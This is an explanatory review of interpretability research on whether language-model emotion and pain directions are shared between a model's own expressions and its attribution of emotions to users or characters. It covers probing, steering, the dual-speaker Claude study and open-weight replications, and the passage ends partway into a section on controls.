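# Testing whether language model emotion directions transfer between self-expression and attribution to others

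## The question and the terms needed to test it

A large language model can express an emotion as its own or attribute one to someone else. When a user asks a chatbot to review a plan, it may write "I'm afraid this will fail". When a frightened user writes that a biopsy result is due tomorrow, the same chatbot may reply that the user is afraid. Researchers can find patterns of activity inside such models that go with a given emotion, and can strengthen a pattern to bring more of that emotion into the text. It is less clear whether the model uses the same pattern in both replies, or one for the fear it expresses and another for the fear it attributes to the user.

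Self-expression means the model produces text in which the character it is voicing shows or reports an emotion. That character is usually the Assistant, the persona that developers train a chat model to play. Attribution means the model represents or states that someone else, such as a user or a person in a story, has an emotion. The bearer is the person or character who has the emotion. None of these terms implies that a model feels anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stress that such patterns can drive behaviour without implying subjective experience.

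The question comes largely from an analogy with human empathy. On one account, sharing another person's feeling relies on brain activity that is also involved in one's own feelings. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models, training them to process prompts about themselves and about others more similarly, with the aim of making them less deceptive. A shared representation of emotion for self and others would at most partly match human empathy, which also requires knowing whose feeling it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists call sharing a feeling without that knowledge emotional contagion.

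### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers. Each layer uses the current list to compute an update, then adds that update to the list. This running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model that Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) examined in *From Encoding to Generation*, h has 3,072 entries and the model has 28 layers.

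Both h and a direction v can be pictured as arrows in a space with 3,072 dimensions. v counts as an emotion direction if its presence in h tracks a given emotion concept and adding it to h promotes that concept in the output.

The usual way to get one is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set P of texts with the emotion and a set C of control texts without it, average the activations within each set, and subtract:

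v = (1/|P|) Σ h(s) over s in P − (1/|C|) Σ h(s) over s in C

The direction v keeps only what differs between the two sets, including unintended differences, so the choice of controls determines what v means. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Their "afraid" direction therefore captures how fear differs from the average emotion. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wanted a direction for pain as distinct from general unpleasantness, so their controls included sentences about fear, anger, disgust, things going badly and harmless bodily sensations. Both teams then removed from v the patterns that account for half of the variation in neutral or control text.

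If every fear text used in the recipe contains the word "afraid" and no control does, v may mostly detect the word. Any two collections of text that share the word will then seem to share a representation of fear. This is a lexical confound, and the opening example has one too, because "I'm afraid" can also introduce bad news politely without expressing fear.

### Reading a direction

The projection of activation h on direction v, h·v/‖v‖, measures how far h extends along v. It gives one number per token or per text. A probe is a simple method for reading information from activations, either this projection or a small classifier fit to them.

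Cosine similarity compares two directions: cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). A value of 1 means that they point the same way, 0 that they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 that they are opposed. Unlike in three dimensions, two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore a weak resemblance, but far more than chance would give. Shared wording could still produce it.

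A probe's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen text with the emotion higher than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

In probe transfer, researchers fit the probe on one perspective, such as texts in which the speaker is afraid, and test it on the other. Neuroscientists call the general procedure cross-condition generalization. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that an ordinary test holds back some trials from every condition, whereas this one holds back whole conditions. Results from human brains are mixed. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* reports that classifiers transferred between felt and observed pain in several regions.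 But *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which the brain pattern that predicted people's own pain failed to predict their ratings of other people's pain, although coarser maps of the two kinds of pain overlapped.

Good transfer is also weaker evidence for a common direction than it looks. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) measures how well a direction separates two sets with d′, the gap between their average projections in units of their standard deviation. Here the two sets are emotion texts and controls. Suppose that activations within each set are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, and that the emotion shifts them equally far in both perspectives. Applying one perspective's probe to the other then multiplies d′ by the cosine between the two directions.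 A d′ of 4 corresponds to an AUC of 0.998. A cosine of 0.7 reduces d′ to 2.8 but the AUC only to about 0.98, and with a cosine of 0.2 the AUC is still 0.71.

### Intervening on a direction

A probe shows that information is present in the activations. It cannot show that the model uses the information, and for that researchers have to change something. Steering adds the direction to the activation while the model runs:

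h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, which researchers often state as a fraction of the typical length of h. For instance, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction at strength 0.5 while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Adding any large enough vector will disturb the output somehow, so a random vector of the same length is a sensible control, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses one.

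In cross-steering, researchers take a direction from one perspective and test its effect in the other. For example, they might add a fear direction derived from the Assistant's own fearful replies, then ask the model how afraid the user is. The readout is what they measure to detect the effect, here the model's rating of the user's fear. In activation patching, researchers instead copy activations from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes.

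### What "self" and "other" can mean

"Self" and "other" can refer to at least three distinctions, which experiments often conflate. The first is between two characters, the assistant and the user. The second depends on whose turn it is, and separates the emotion of whoever is speaking at the current token from that of their conversation partner. The third is purely grammatical, between first and third person.

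Whether the fear in "I'm afraid this will fail" counts as self or other can depend on which contrast an experiment uses. When the Assistant writes the sentence about a plan, the fear counts as self under every contrast, because it belongs to the Assistant, to the present speaker and to a grammatical "I". When a user writes it about a new business, the fear still belongs to the present speaker and to an "I", but an experiment contrasting Assistant with user would count it as other. If the Assistant then quotes the user's sentence before answering, the fear belongs to the user, who is no longer the present speaker, so it counts as self only by grammar.

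Studies measure different contrasts depending on the texts they use. Tagliabue and colleagues built matched sentences that swap "I" and "my" for "he", "she" or "they", which tests a difference in grammatical person. When a model reads such a sentence as plain text outside a chat, "I" refers to an anonymous narrator, not the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues and varied the two speakers' emotions independently, which separates whose turn it is from which character is speaking. They found that the emotion directions for the present speaker and the other speaker were nearly orthogonal, whichever of the two was the Assistant.

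The comparison can also confuse a change of bearer with the difference between reading and writing. Self-expression is usually text that the model generates, while attribution usually starts from text that it reads. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses third-person descriptions for its main comparisons, citing earlier work by Jeong that showed role-play and first-person generation can shift the extracted direction. A gap between a "self" direction from generated replies and an "other" direction from stories may therefore have nothing to do with the bearer.

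### The hypotheses as a sum

A simple sum makes the rival answers easier to compare. For an emotion e with bearer b, write the activation as

h(e, b) = f(e) + g(b) + m(e, b) + everything else

where f(e) is the emotion content, g(b) marks the bearer, and m(e, b) is a binding term: whatever the activation contains for this emotion in this bearer beyond the two separate contributions.

The binding term m is needed to record who feels what when one activation represents both speakers. Suppose the user is afraid and the Assistant is calm. Without m, the total is f(afraid) + f(calm) + g(user) + g(Assistant), which is also the total for a calm user and a frightened Assistant. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, analyzed this ambiguity in macaques choosing between two gambles, whose neurons had to keep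 track of which value was on which side of a screen. In their theory, a larger interaction term, which corresponds to m, reduces mix-ups but makes a decoder trained on one side transfer less well to the other.

A language model has another way to bind attributes to entities, because it keeps a separate activation for every token. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA 30B short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model adds a tag vector to each name and a corresponding one to each country, then matches the tags to answer a question. Swapping only the countries' tags cut accuracy on the two people from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03, as expected if the model now paired Alice with Thailand. Swapping the names' tags as well restored accuracy to 0.97 and 0.99. Adding vectors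 can therefore bind attributes to entities, provided that each token holds only one item. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) complicates this account by distinguishing positional, lexical and reflexive binding mechanisms.

Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions rather than countries, and their results are compatible with this kind of retrieval. They used 16 short texts in which two people had different emotions. When the text mentioned either person again, the projection on that person's emotion direction started low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the projection on the other person's emotion direction stayed low.

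The sum also shows what a difference of means picks up. If the emotion texts and the controls have the same bearer, g(b) cancels, which leaves

v(self) = s + m(self) and v(other) = s + m(other)

with s for the shared emotion content and m for the bearer-dependent part, each net of its controls. A model could thus record the bearer perfectly well through g(b) and still use one emotion direction for everybody. Evidence that a model knows who is afraid does not count against a shared direction.

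Under the hypothesis of one shared direction, the m parts are negligible and v(self) and v(other) coincide up to noise.

Under the hypothesis of a shared direction s plus a bearer-dependent part m, neither s nor m is negligible. If the two m parts are equally long and at right angles to s and to each other, the cosine between the directions is ‖s‖²/(‖s‖² + ‖m‖²), so a cosine of 0.7 means the bearer-dependent part is about two-thirds as long as the shared one. The bearer can also change how far activations move along the direction without changing the direction itself. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, seems to have found both effects for pain. In three models, first-person and third-person pain directions had cosines of 0.63 to 0.73, and the first-person direction separated third-person pain from controls with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97, close to what the d′ arithmetic predicts.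 First-person pain projected about twice as far as third-person pain.

The remaining hypothesis is that the self and other directions are separate but arranged the same way. Here s is negligible, but fear lies near anxiety and far from joy in both sets, and a single rotation turns every self direction into the corresponding other direction. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in neurons recorded while people chased prey in a video game. The ten main patterns in the map of the player's own position captured 70.7% of that map's variance but only 12.4% of the variance in the map of the caught prey's position. A linear transformation could still partly predict one map from the other.

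| Hypothesis | Probe transfer | Cross-steering | Activation patching, copying only the part of h along the other perspective's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | AUC as high as within one perspective, and projections equally large | As strong as steering with the perspective's own direction | The emotion changes fully; the bearer stays the same |
| Shared direction plus a bearer-dependent part | Above chance, with a lower AUC or unequal projections | Works, but more weakly than the perspective's own direction | The emotion changes part of the way |
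| Separate directions, same layout | Near chance, until a rotation lines up the two sets | No better than a random direction of equal length, until rotated | Little or no change, until rotated |

The restriction in the patching column matters because copying the whole activation copies g(b) and m along with the emotion, so it may change the answer under any of the hypotheses.

A matching layout alone is weak evidence for the rotation prediction. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found much of the arrangement of emotions already present in the model's fixed token vectors, before any layer had processed context. And if researchers allow any linear transformation instead of a strict rotation, they can map 171 emotion directions onto almost any other 171 in a space of several thousand dimensions, whatever the model is doing.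 The transformation therefore has to work on emotions that were not used to fit it. When Chericoni and colleagues ran the equivalent check on their position maps, the share of variance that the player's map explained in the map of the caught prey dropped from 0.40 to 0.29, still well above a shuffled baseline.

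## Emotion directions for the current speaker and the other speaker in dialogue

In an ordinary chat, the two speakers' emotions tend to be correlated. A user who shares good news gets a cheerful reply, so a direction for the user's joy would also capture the Assistant's joy. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues, in work published in April 2026, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations in which the speakers' emotions were unrelated, then examined how the same model represented each emotion when reading the conversations.

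### Four directions for each emotion

Each conversation was between a person and an AI and ran for 6 to 10 exchanges. It started from one of the 100 everyday topics that the researchers also used for their stories, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The researchers randomly assigned one emotion to the person and one to the AI, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. Claude had to convey both emotions through tone and word choice, without naming them or using synonyms. The researchers then changed the speaker labels to "Human" and "Assistant", as in a real chat, and recorded Claude's activations on the finished text.

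Every conversation contains two emotions, one for the Human and one for the Assistant, and two sets of tokens, the Human's turns and the Assistant's. Pairing each speaker's emotion with each set of tokens gives four directions for each of the 171 emotions. For fear, the two present-speaker directions are the Assistant's fear on the Assistant's tokens and the Human's fear on the Human's tokens. The two other-speaker directions are the Human's fear on the Assistant's tokens and the Assistant's fear on the Human's tokens.

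The random pairing keeps these directions from contaminating each other. Suppose the activation on an Assistant token is roughly

h = p(Assistant's emotion) + o(Human's emotion) + everything else

where p is the contribution of the present speaker's emotion and o that of the other speaker's. To get a direction for the Assistant's fear, average h over all conversations with a frightened Assistant. The Humans in those conversations have all sorts of emotions, so the o terms average out to about the same vector as they would for a happy or a bored Assistant. Subtracting the mean across emotions then removes it. If frightened Assistants mostly talked to frightened Humans, part of o(afraid) would survive the subtraction.

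Three simple accounts of how a model might represent fear make different predictions about the four directions:

| Account | Assistant's fear and Human's fear, each on the bearer's own tokens | Assistant's fear on its own tokens and on the Human's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One direction for everyone | Similar | Similar |
| One direction per character | Different | Similar |
| One direction for whoever is speaking, another for their partner | Similar | Different |
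| Result in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Highly similar | Nearly orthogonal |

The two other-speaker directions also closely resembled each other.

In Claude, the direction for the Assistant's fear changed almost completely when the turn passed to the Human, and the direction that had represented the Assistant's fear now represented the Human's. This counts against an Assistant-specific direction, which would stay the same whether the Assistant was speaking or listening. It also counts against a single direction for the current speaker's fear and the other speaker's, since the two are nearly orthogonal on the same Assistant tokens. Which hypothesis from the previous section holds therefore depends on what "self" means. Claude seems to use one shared direction for the Assistant and the user as characters, but it uses separate directions for the current speaker and the other speaker.

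The researchers repeated the analysis with the labels "Person 1" and "Person 2". In one version Claude read the bare transcript, and in another the whole conversation appeared as a story that the Assistant was telling at a user's request. Both gave directions very similar to the originals. The story version is more informative because the directions still followed the characters' turns even though the Assistant produces every token, including both characters' lines. "Present speaker" therefore means the character whose line it is, who need not be the Assistant even when the Assistant is writing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper on what language models lack, describes such representations as "relationally indexed".

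Subtracting the mean cancels the bearer term g(b), so the method cannot detect if Claude marks the Assistant in the same way for every emotion. It can only detect an Assistant-specific way of representing particular emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues say they cannot rule out that they missed one.

### Traces of a reaction in the other-speaker directions

Nearly orthogonal directions can still overlap somewhat. For six emotions, the researchers listed the present-speaker directions closest to the other-speaker direction. The other-speaker direction for fear has a cosine of 0.205 with the present-speaker direction for fear. That is well above chance, but it is closer to the present-speaker directions for "valiant" (0.268), "paranoid" (0.251) and "vigilant" (0.219). The other-speaker direction for anger is closest to the present-speaker directions for "sorry" (0.355) and "guilty" (0.338),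 and the present-speaker direction for anger is not among the six closest.

The researchers suggest that an other-speaker direction also contains something of how the present speaker might react, and steering results support this. Some matches fit this idea: an angry partner goes with apology, and a frightened one with courage. Others are odder: a nervous partner goes with impatience and irritation, and a happy one with astonishment (0.304) and disgust (0.291). Across all 171 emotions, high-arousal (more activated or intense) emotions in one speaker tended to go with low-arousal ones in the other (r = −0.47). Valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, showed practically no relationship between the speakers (r = 0.07).

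Because of this overlap, a small positive score from a present-speaker probe for fear could be mistaken for weak evidence of a shared fear direction. The probe may give such a score on the Assistant's tokens while the user is frightened, but a probe for "valiant" would respond more strongly to the same signal.

The overlap could also be an artefact of how Claude wrote the dialogues. The emotion labels were assigned at random, so they are unrelated, but Claude may not have written every pairing equally well. An apologetic AI facing an angry person is easier to write than a blissful one, so Claude may have included some apology where the instructions asked for bliss. The direction for an angry partner would then contain a trace of apology. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this problem, and add that such a bias may still reflect the emotional responses Claude expects, because Claude wrote the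 dialogues.

### Where the story-based directions fit

Most of the paper uses directions derived from short stories rather than dialogues. These align more closely with the present-speaker directions than with the other-speaker ones. On a set of prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, the story and present-speaker probes gave similar readings, with a mean R² of 0.66 across emotions, though agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving". On about 6,300 transcripts of Claude's own behaviour in evaluations, the mean correlation was 0.65, or roughly 42% shared variance.

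The story directions average over first-person and third-person stories, so their resemblance to the present-speaker directions could come largely from the first-person ones. Sofroniew and colleagues call them third-person stories, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* repeats the description, but the prompt asked Claude for a mix of third-person and first-person narration, and many of the published samples have a narrator who says "I". If the stories were all about third parties, the resemblance would be good evidence that Claude attributes fear to a character with the direction it uses for a speaker's own fear. Only separate directions for the two kinds of narration would show whether the resemblance depends on the first-person stories.

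Better evidence about third parties comes from the test described earlier, in which a person's emotion reappeared when the text mentioned that person again. One such person was a calm friend, who was neither the speaker nor the speaker's conversation partner. Her calm showed up on the story-based direction, which resembles the present-speaker direction. This suggests that the other-speaker direction does not represent other people's emotions in general. It may apply only to the partner in a conversation, and the model may represent the emotions of a person under discussion as it does a speaker's. However, the team did not report projections on the other-speaker directions in this test, so the friend's calm could have appeared there too.

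### Emotions at one point in the text and lasting states

If the same direction represents the emotion of whoever is speaking, its value should change when the turn does. Sofroniew and colleagues checked this with eight messages to which a sensible reply would have a different emotional tone from the user's. In one, the user has just put an entire retirement account into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The story-based projections on the punctuation that ended the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those on the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The projection on "loving" was higher at the colon in all eight cases. Because the researchers chose the messages for this mismatch, a low correlation was partly to be expected. The result shows that the projections can differ between the two positions but is little evidence of how often they do.

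They then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. Projections at the colon correlated with the average over the reply at 0.87, against 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. Much of the reply's emotional tone is thus present before its first word. The user's message still predicts a fair amount, because even a reply that does not share the user's emotion depends on that message. The three correlations probably come from different selections of emotions, so it would be unwise to combine them. If they all described the same data, 0.59 would be about the highest value possible given the other two.

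A "local" representation can still carry emotional context beyond a single word. In another test, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either really "hard" or really "good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the two versions differed mainly at the changed word. In late layers, the difference in the "happy" projection persisted through the party description and was very pronounced at the colon after "Assistant".

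The projection also doesn't always match what the speaker claims to feel. When a user reported feeling great after a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the "terrified" projection rose on the user's own tokens. The researchers say these directions track the "operative emotion", the one most relevant to the current text and to predicting what comes next. This is usually, but evidently not always, the speaker's emotion.

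If a character had an emotion in the human sense, it would last beyond the sentence that expresses it. To look for this lasting state, the team created transcripts that began by describing a speaker's real emotion, then varied what the speaker said next. They trained a single classifier to identify which of 15 emotions was the real one, using the activations on the speaker's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

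| What the speaker does | Accuracy on held-out transcripts |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays another | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The classifier's apparent success did not carry over to natural documents. The passages that activated its directions most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and activations were very low overall. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data.

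Some of those quirks may have come from how the transcripts were made. In four of the five conditions, Claude or another model wrote the description and the speaker's words together, so the wording could reveal an emotion it was supposed to conceal. For the neutral topics, the team added a new description to existing everyday dialogues, so the wording could not reveal the emotion in this way. Accuracy there was 38.6%, about half that of the other conditions but still nearly six times chance. However, the description names the emotion, and attention lets a model look back at it from any later token, so this result could reflect memory of the text rather than a lasting emotional state. Sofroniew and colleagues think that if Claude does keep such a state for a character, it does so nonlinearly or in the stored vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens.

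The researchers averaged activations over the transcripts with hidden emotions, in which a speaker was, for example, angry but appeared calm, to obtain what they call emotion deflection directions. The one for anger responds to phrases such as "I am not angry" where anger would be natural. Its cosine similarity with the ordinary anger direction is very low. After the researchers removed almost everything the deflection directions share with the story-based directions, about 80% of each deflection direction's length remained.

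The directions for shown and hidden anger can be nearly unrelated even when both belong to the same speaker. An Assistant trained to stay polite may mask emotions that users express freely. If researchers took the "self" direction from such an Assistant and the "other" direction from openly angry users, they could find a cosine near zero and wrongly attribute it to the difference between self and other.

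### Orthogonal directions with the same layout

The researchers also calculated the cosine between every pair of emotions, once for the present-speaker directions and once for the other-speaker directions, giving a 171-by-171 table for each set. The two tables were very similar, which fits the hypothesis that the sets have separate directions with the same layout.

A toy example with three emotions in four dimensions shows how this can happen:

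| Emotion | Present-speaker direction | Other-speaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.6, −0.8) |
| Joy | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) |
| Sadness | (−0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) |

Every direction has length 1. The cosines between emotions are the same in both columns, at −0.28 for fear and joy, 0 for fear and sadness, and −0.96 for joy and sadness. But any direction from the first column has a cosine of 0 with any direction from the second, because the two columns use different coordinates.

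If the other speaker is sad, this adds three units of other-speaker sadness to the activation, giving h = (0, 0, 2.4, −1.8). The present-speaker probes for fear, joy and sadness all give a score of 0, so direct probe transfer fails at any threshold.

The next step is to learn a rotation from fear and joy. The rotation that maps both present-speaker directions onto their other-speaker counterparts turns (x, y, 0, 0) into (0, 0, −y, x). It maps present-speaker sadness, which was not used in the fitting, to (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6). With the rotated probes, h scores 0 for fear, −2.88 for joy and 3 for sadness, so the correct emotion, sadness, scores highest.

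In a larger space too, if two sets of unit vectors have exactly the same pairwise cosines, some rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, maps one set onto the other. In real data the cosines match only approximately, so how much emotion information would survive the mapping has to be measured. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the cosines and the two tables, but did not report how accurately a present-speaker probe classifies the other speaker's emotion, either directly or after a learned rotation. The claim that transfer would fail without the rotation and succeed with it is therefore a prediction from the geometry.

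Even a successful rotation could reflect little more than word meanings, as Hollowell's result on token vectors suggests. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) similarly reports that averaged static word vectors, which do not vary with context, reproduce much of the evidence that story-based directions encode emotion concepts.

It would be more interesting to find a step in the model that performs the rotation. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. Such a matrix could in principle map the present-speaker direction for fear on the user's tokens to the other-speaker direction for fear on the Assistant's tokens. Finding one would show that the model itself connects the two sets of directions, which a matching pair of tables cannot show.

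Within a single model, too, the overall layout of emotion directions can stay similar while individual directions change. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion directions across the layers of Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. A similarity measure that ignores orientation stayed at 0.73 or above for every pair of layers. But the direction that best matched human ratings of pleasantness changed a lot, with absolute cosine similarities of at most about 0.55 even between neighbouring layers. Some of that instability may be noise, since the study used only nine stories per emotion. A researcher who compares a self direction from one layer with an other direction from a different layer may mistake a difference between layers for a difference between self and other.

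### What synthetic dialogue leaves open

All the directions in the two-speaker study come from text that Claude wrote on request. Hollowell, who replicated part of the work, quotes the original team's warning that directions from such stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". The team also could not be sure that its directions captured only the intended emotions.

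Another problem is that the text is off-policy, meaning the model did not produce it in the situation under study. Claude wrote the dialogues as an author inventing both speakers, then read them with one speaker labeled "Assistant". That Assistant could be spiteful, infatuated or hysterical, moods Claude rarely adopts in its own replies, so Claude may have processed it as just another character. This design could miss a special representation of the Assistant's emotions if it operates only while Claude composes its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that relying on off-policy synthetic text may partly explain why all characters seemed to have equal status.

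Some of the supporting tests used text that Claude produced, including the 20-token replies and the evaluation transcripts. Those results make it unlikely that the directions apply only to invented dialogue. The gap remains, though, because the researchers measured existing directions on Claude's replies and did not derive new ones from them.

### Replications in open-weight models

Claude's parameters are not public, so several independent researchers have tried to reproduce the story-based directions in open-weight models, which anyone can download. None of the four replications discussed here repeated the comparison between speakers.

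Hollowell followed the original method most closely. He had Claude write 205,200 new stories and extracted directions for the same 171 emotions from a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as a chat assistant. The main axis of variation among the directions accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude, and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis correlated with arousal at 0.67, but only in later layers and with the full set of emotions, so he did not count that result as replicated. He left out the analyses that involve an assistant. The speaker comparison would not need an assistant, since Claude showed the same pattern when the speakers were labeled "Person 1" and "Person 2", so researchers could run it on a model like his.

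Van der Ben and colleagues tested Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. Valence again emerged clearly, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation for arousal reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model processed them. Different source texts can thus change the geometry within the same model, so a self–other comparison that uses a different kind of text for each side could find differences that come from the texts.

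*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* covers identifying and validating emotion directions in Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to the first part of the original paper. The speaker comparison is in the original paper's second part.

The least favourable result comes from *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026). Across a range of small models and 20 emotions, opposites such as happy and sad never had a negative cosine, and the lowest value for happy and sad was 0.322. Jeong concluded that the original method does not carry over to small models. However, Jeong subtracted the average activation on neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. Subtracting the neutral average leaves in whatever all emotional passages have in common, which pushes every cosine up. Directions made with the original method sum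 to zero, so at least some pairs must have negative cosines.

If researchers compute the fear directions for the current speaker and the other speaker by subtracting activations on neutral text, the two directions can resemble each other merely because both come from emotional writing.

Jeong's study also measures the difference between reading and writing, which can be mistaken for a difference in whose emotion it is. In all seven comparisons, directions from model-generated stories separated the emotions better than directions from passages the model only read. In SmolLM2 1.7B, the average cosine similarity between directions for different emotions was 0.357 for generated stories and 0.665 for passages. The two methods also differed in the number of texts and in which token the activations came from, so the gap can't be attributed to writing versus reading alone.

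## Pain directions: one's own pain, another's pain and harm aimed at the model

Pain has had more direct self–other tests than fear, sadness or joy, largely because of how Tagliabue and colleagues defined it. They wanted to know whether language models have an internal state that works as pain does in people and animals. Because people can think about anyone's pain but feel only their own, they argued that a direction that responded equally to "I'm in pain" and "someone is in pain" would be a weak candidate for such a state. Their definition of pain also covers grief, humiliation and acting against one's values under pressure, which brings it close to what other studies call emotion. The first version of their paper appeared in September 2026, and the third, at the end of October, added most of the self–other controls.

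### Building the pain direction

The core dataset has 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical pain, grief and loss, humiliation or exclusion, moral injury, and "cognitive" pain, meaning sustained confusion or repeated failure. The other five are controls, most of which share some property with pain without describing pain. For example, fear involves a threat without harm, and sunlight on the skin is a bodily sensation that doesn't hurt. Each text ends with "I feel:", as in "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The researchers read the activation at the final colon, where the model is about to name a feeling. They wrote the set twice, once from a rigid template that changes only a word or two between categories and once in freer language, and gave each version a first-person and a third-person form.

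The pain direction v starts as a difference of means between the pain categories and the controls. Such a difference can pick up patterns that vary a lot among sentences anyway and have nothing to do with pain. To remove them, the researchers found the main axes of variation among the control sentences, u₁ to u_k, taking enough of them to cover half the variance. They then subtracted the part of v that lies along each axis and scaled the result to length 1:

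v̂ ∝ v − Σ (uᵢ·v) uᵢ

The directions came from 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, at whichever layer best separated held-out sentences (the extraction layer). The direction from the freer sentences separated held-out pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. It worked about as well in the eleven models that had no training as assistants. The direction therefore can't depend on the Assistant persona, although later training could have tied it to that persona.

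The meaning of the pain direction depends heavily on the controls. Its average cosine was 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust). When the researchers rebuilt all the directions against the same neutral sentences, those cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The original pain direction is thus closer to what distinguishes pain from fear, anger and bad news than to pain as a whole.

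### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

The sentences describe human situations, so Tagliabue and colleagues also wrote 420 short conversations, 20 in each of 21 categories. In eleven categories, the user mistreats or pressures the model, for example by gaslighting it, repeatedly rejecting its work, or threatening to shut it down. In five, the user is suffering, for example from a kidney stone or a bereavement. The other five are neutral. The researchers projected the activation at the last token, just before the model replies, and converted the projections to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each one is from the model's average over all 420 conversations.

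| Direction | Harm to the model | User's suffering | Neutral conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

On the pain direction, harm to the model scored above the user's suffering in all 25 models, and above neutral conversation in 23. On the fear and negative emotion directions, the user's suffering scored above harm to the model, though by only 0.06 for negative emotion.

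More than half of the conversations involve harm to the model, so a z-score of zero is not a neutral score. Relative to the neutral conversations, the fear score rose by 0.90 for harm to the model and by 1.12 for the user's suffering. The fear direction, which came from first-person sentences, therefore responded strongly to both. The pain score rose by 0.78 for harm to the model and fell by 0.25 for the user's suffering.

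That fall comes almost entirely from one category. Users in physical pain scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories and well below casual chat. The other four kinds of suffering must average about −0.39, almost the neutral score. The pain direction does not seem to respond to a user's grief or crisis, and there is little sign that such suffering generally pushes it below neutral.

The contrast between pain and fear in the table is also less clear than it looks, because the directions have different baselines. Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted all five controls, including fear and anger, to get the pain direction, but only neutral sentences to get the others. The fear direction therefore keeps much of what unpleasant situations have in common, and a conversation about a bereavement shares much of that. A pain direction with a neutral baseline would closely resemble the negative-emotion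 direction and might respond to the user's suffering too. The researchers used alternative baselines to compare cosines, but report conversation scores only for the original directions.

The coming reply may partly explain a low pain score for a user in crisis. The researchers checked which words each direction makes more or less likely when the model converts it directly into token probabilities. The pain direction promoted "hurt", "worthless" and "rejected", and suppressed "calm" and "relaxed" but also "fear" and "concern". A user in crisis calls for a concerned reply, and in Claude the activation just before a reply largely reflects the emotional tone of that reply. The score could therefore be low because the Assistant is about to express concern, and the model might still represent the user's pain somewhere else.

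### Controls for words and grammar

The two sets of conversations differ in tone and topic as well as in who gets hurt. Users who harm the model are hostile, while users who are suffering talk about illness, loss and abuse. Tagliabue and colleagues ran three controls for these differences.

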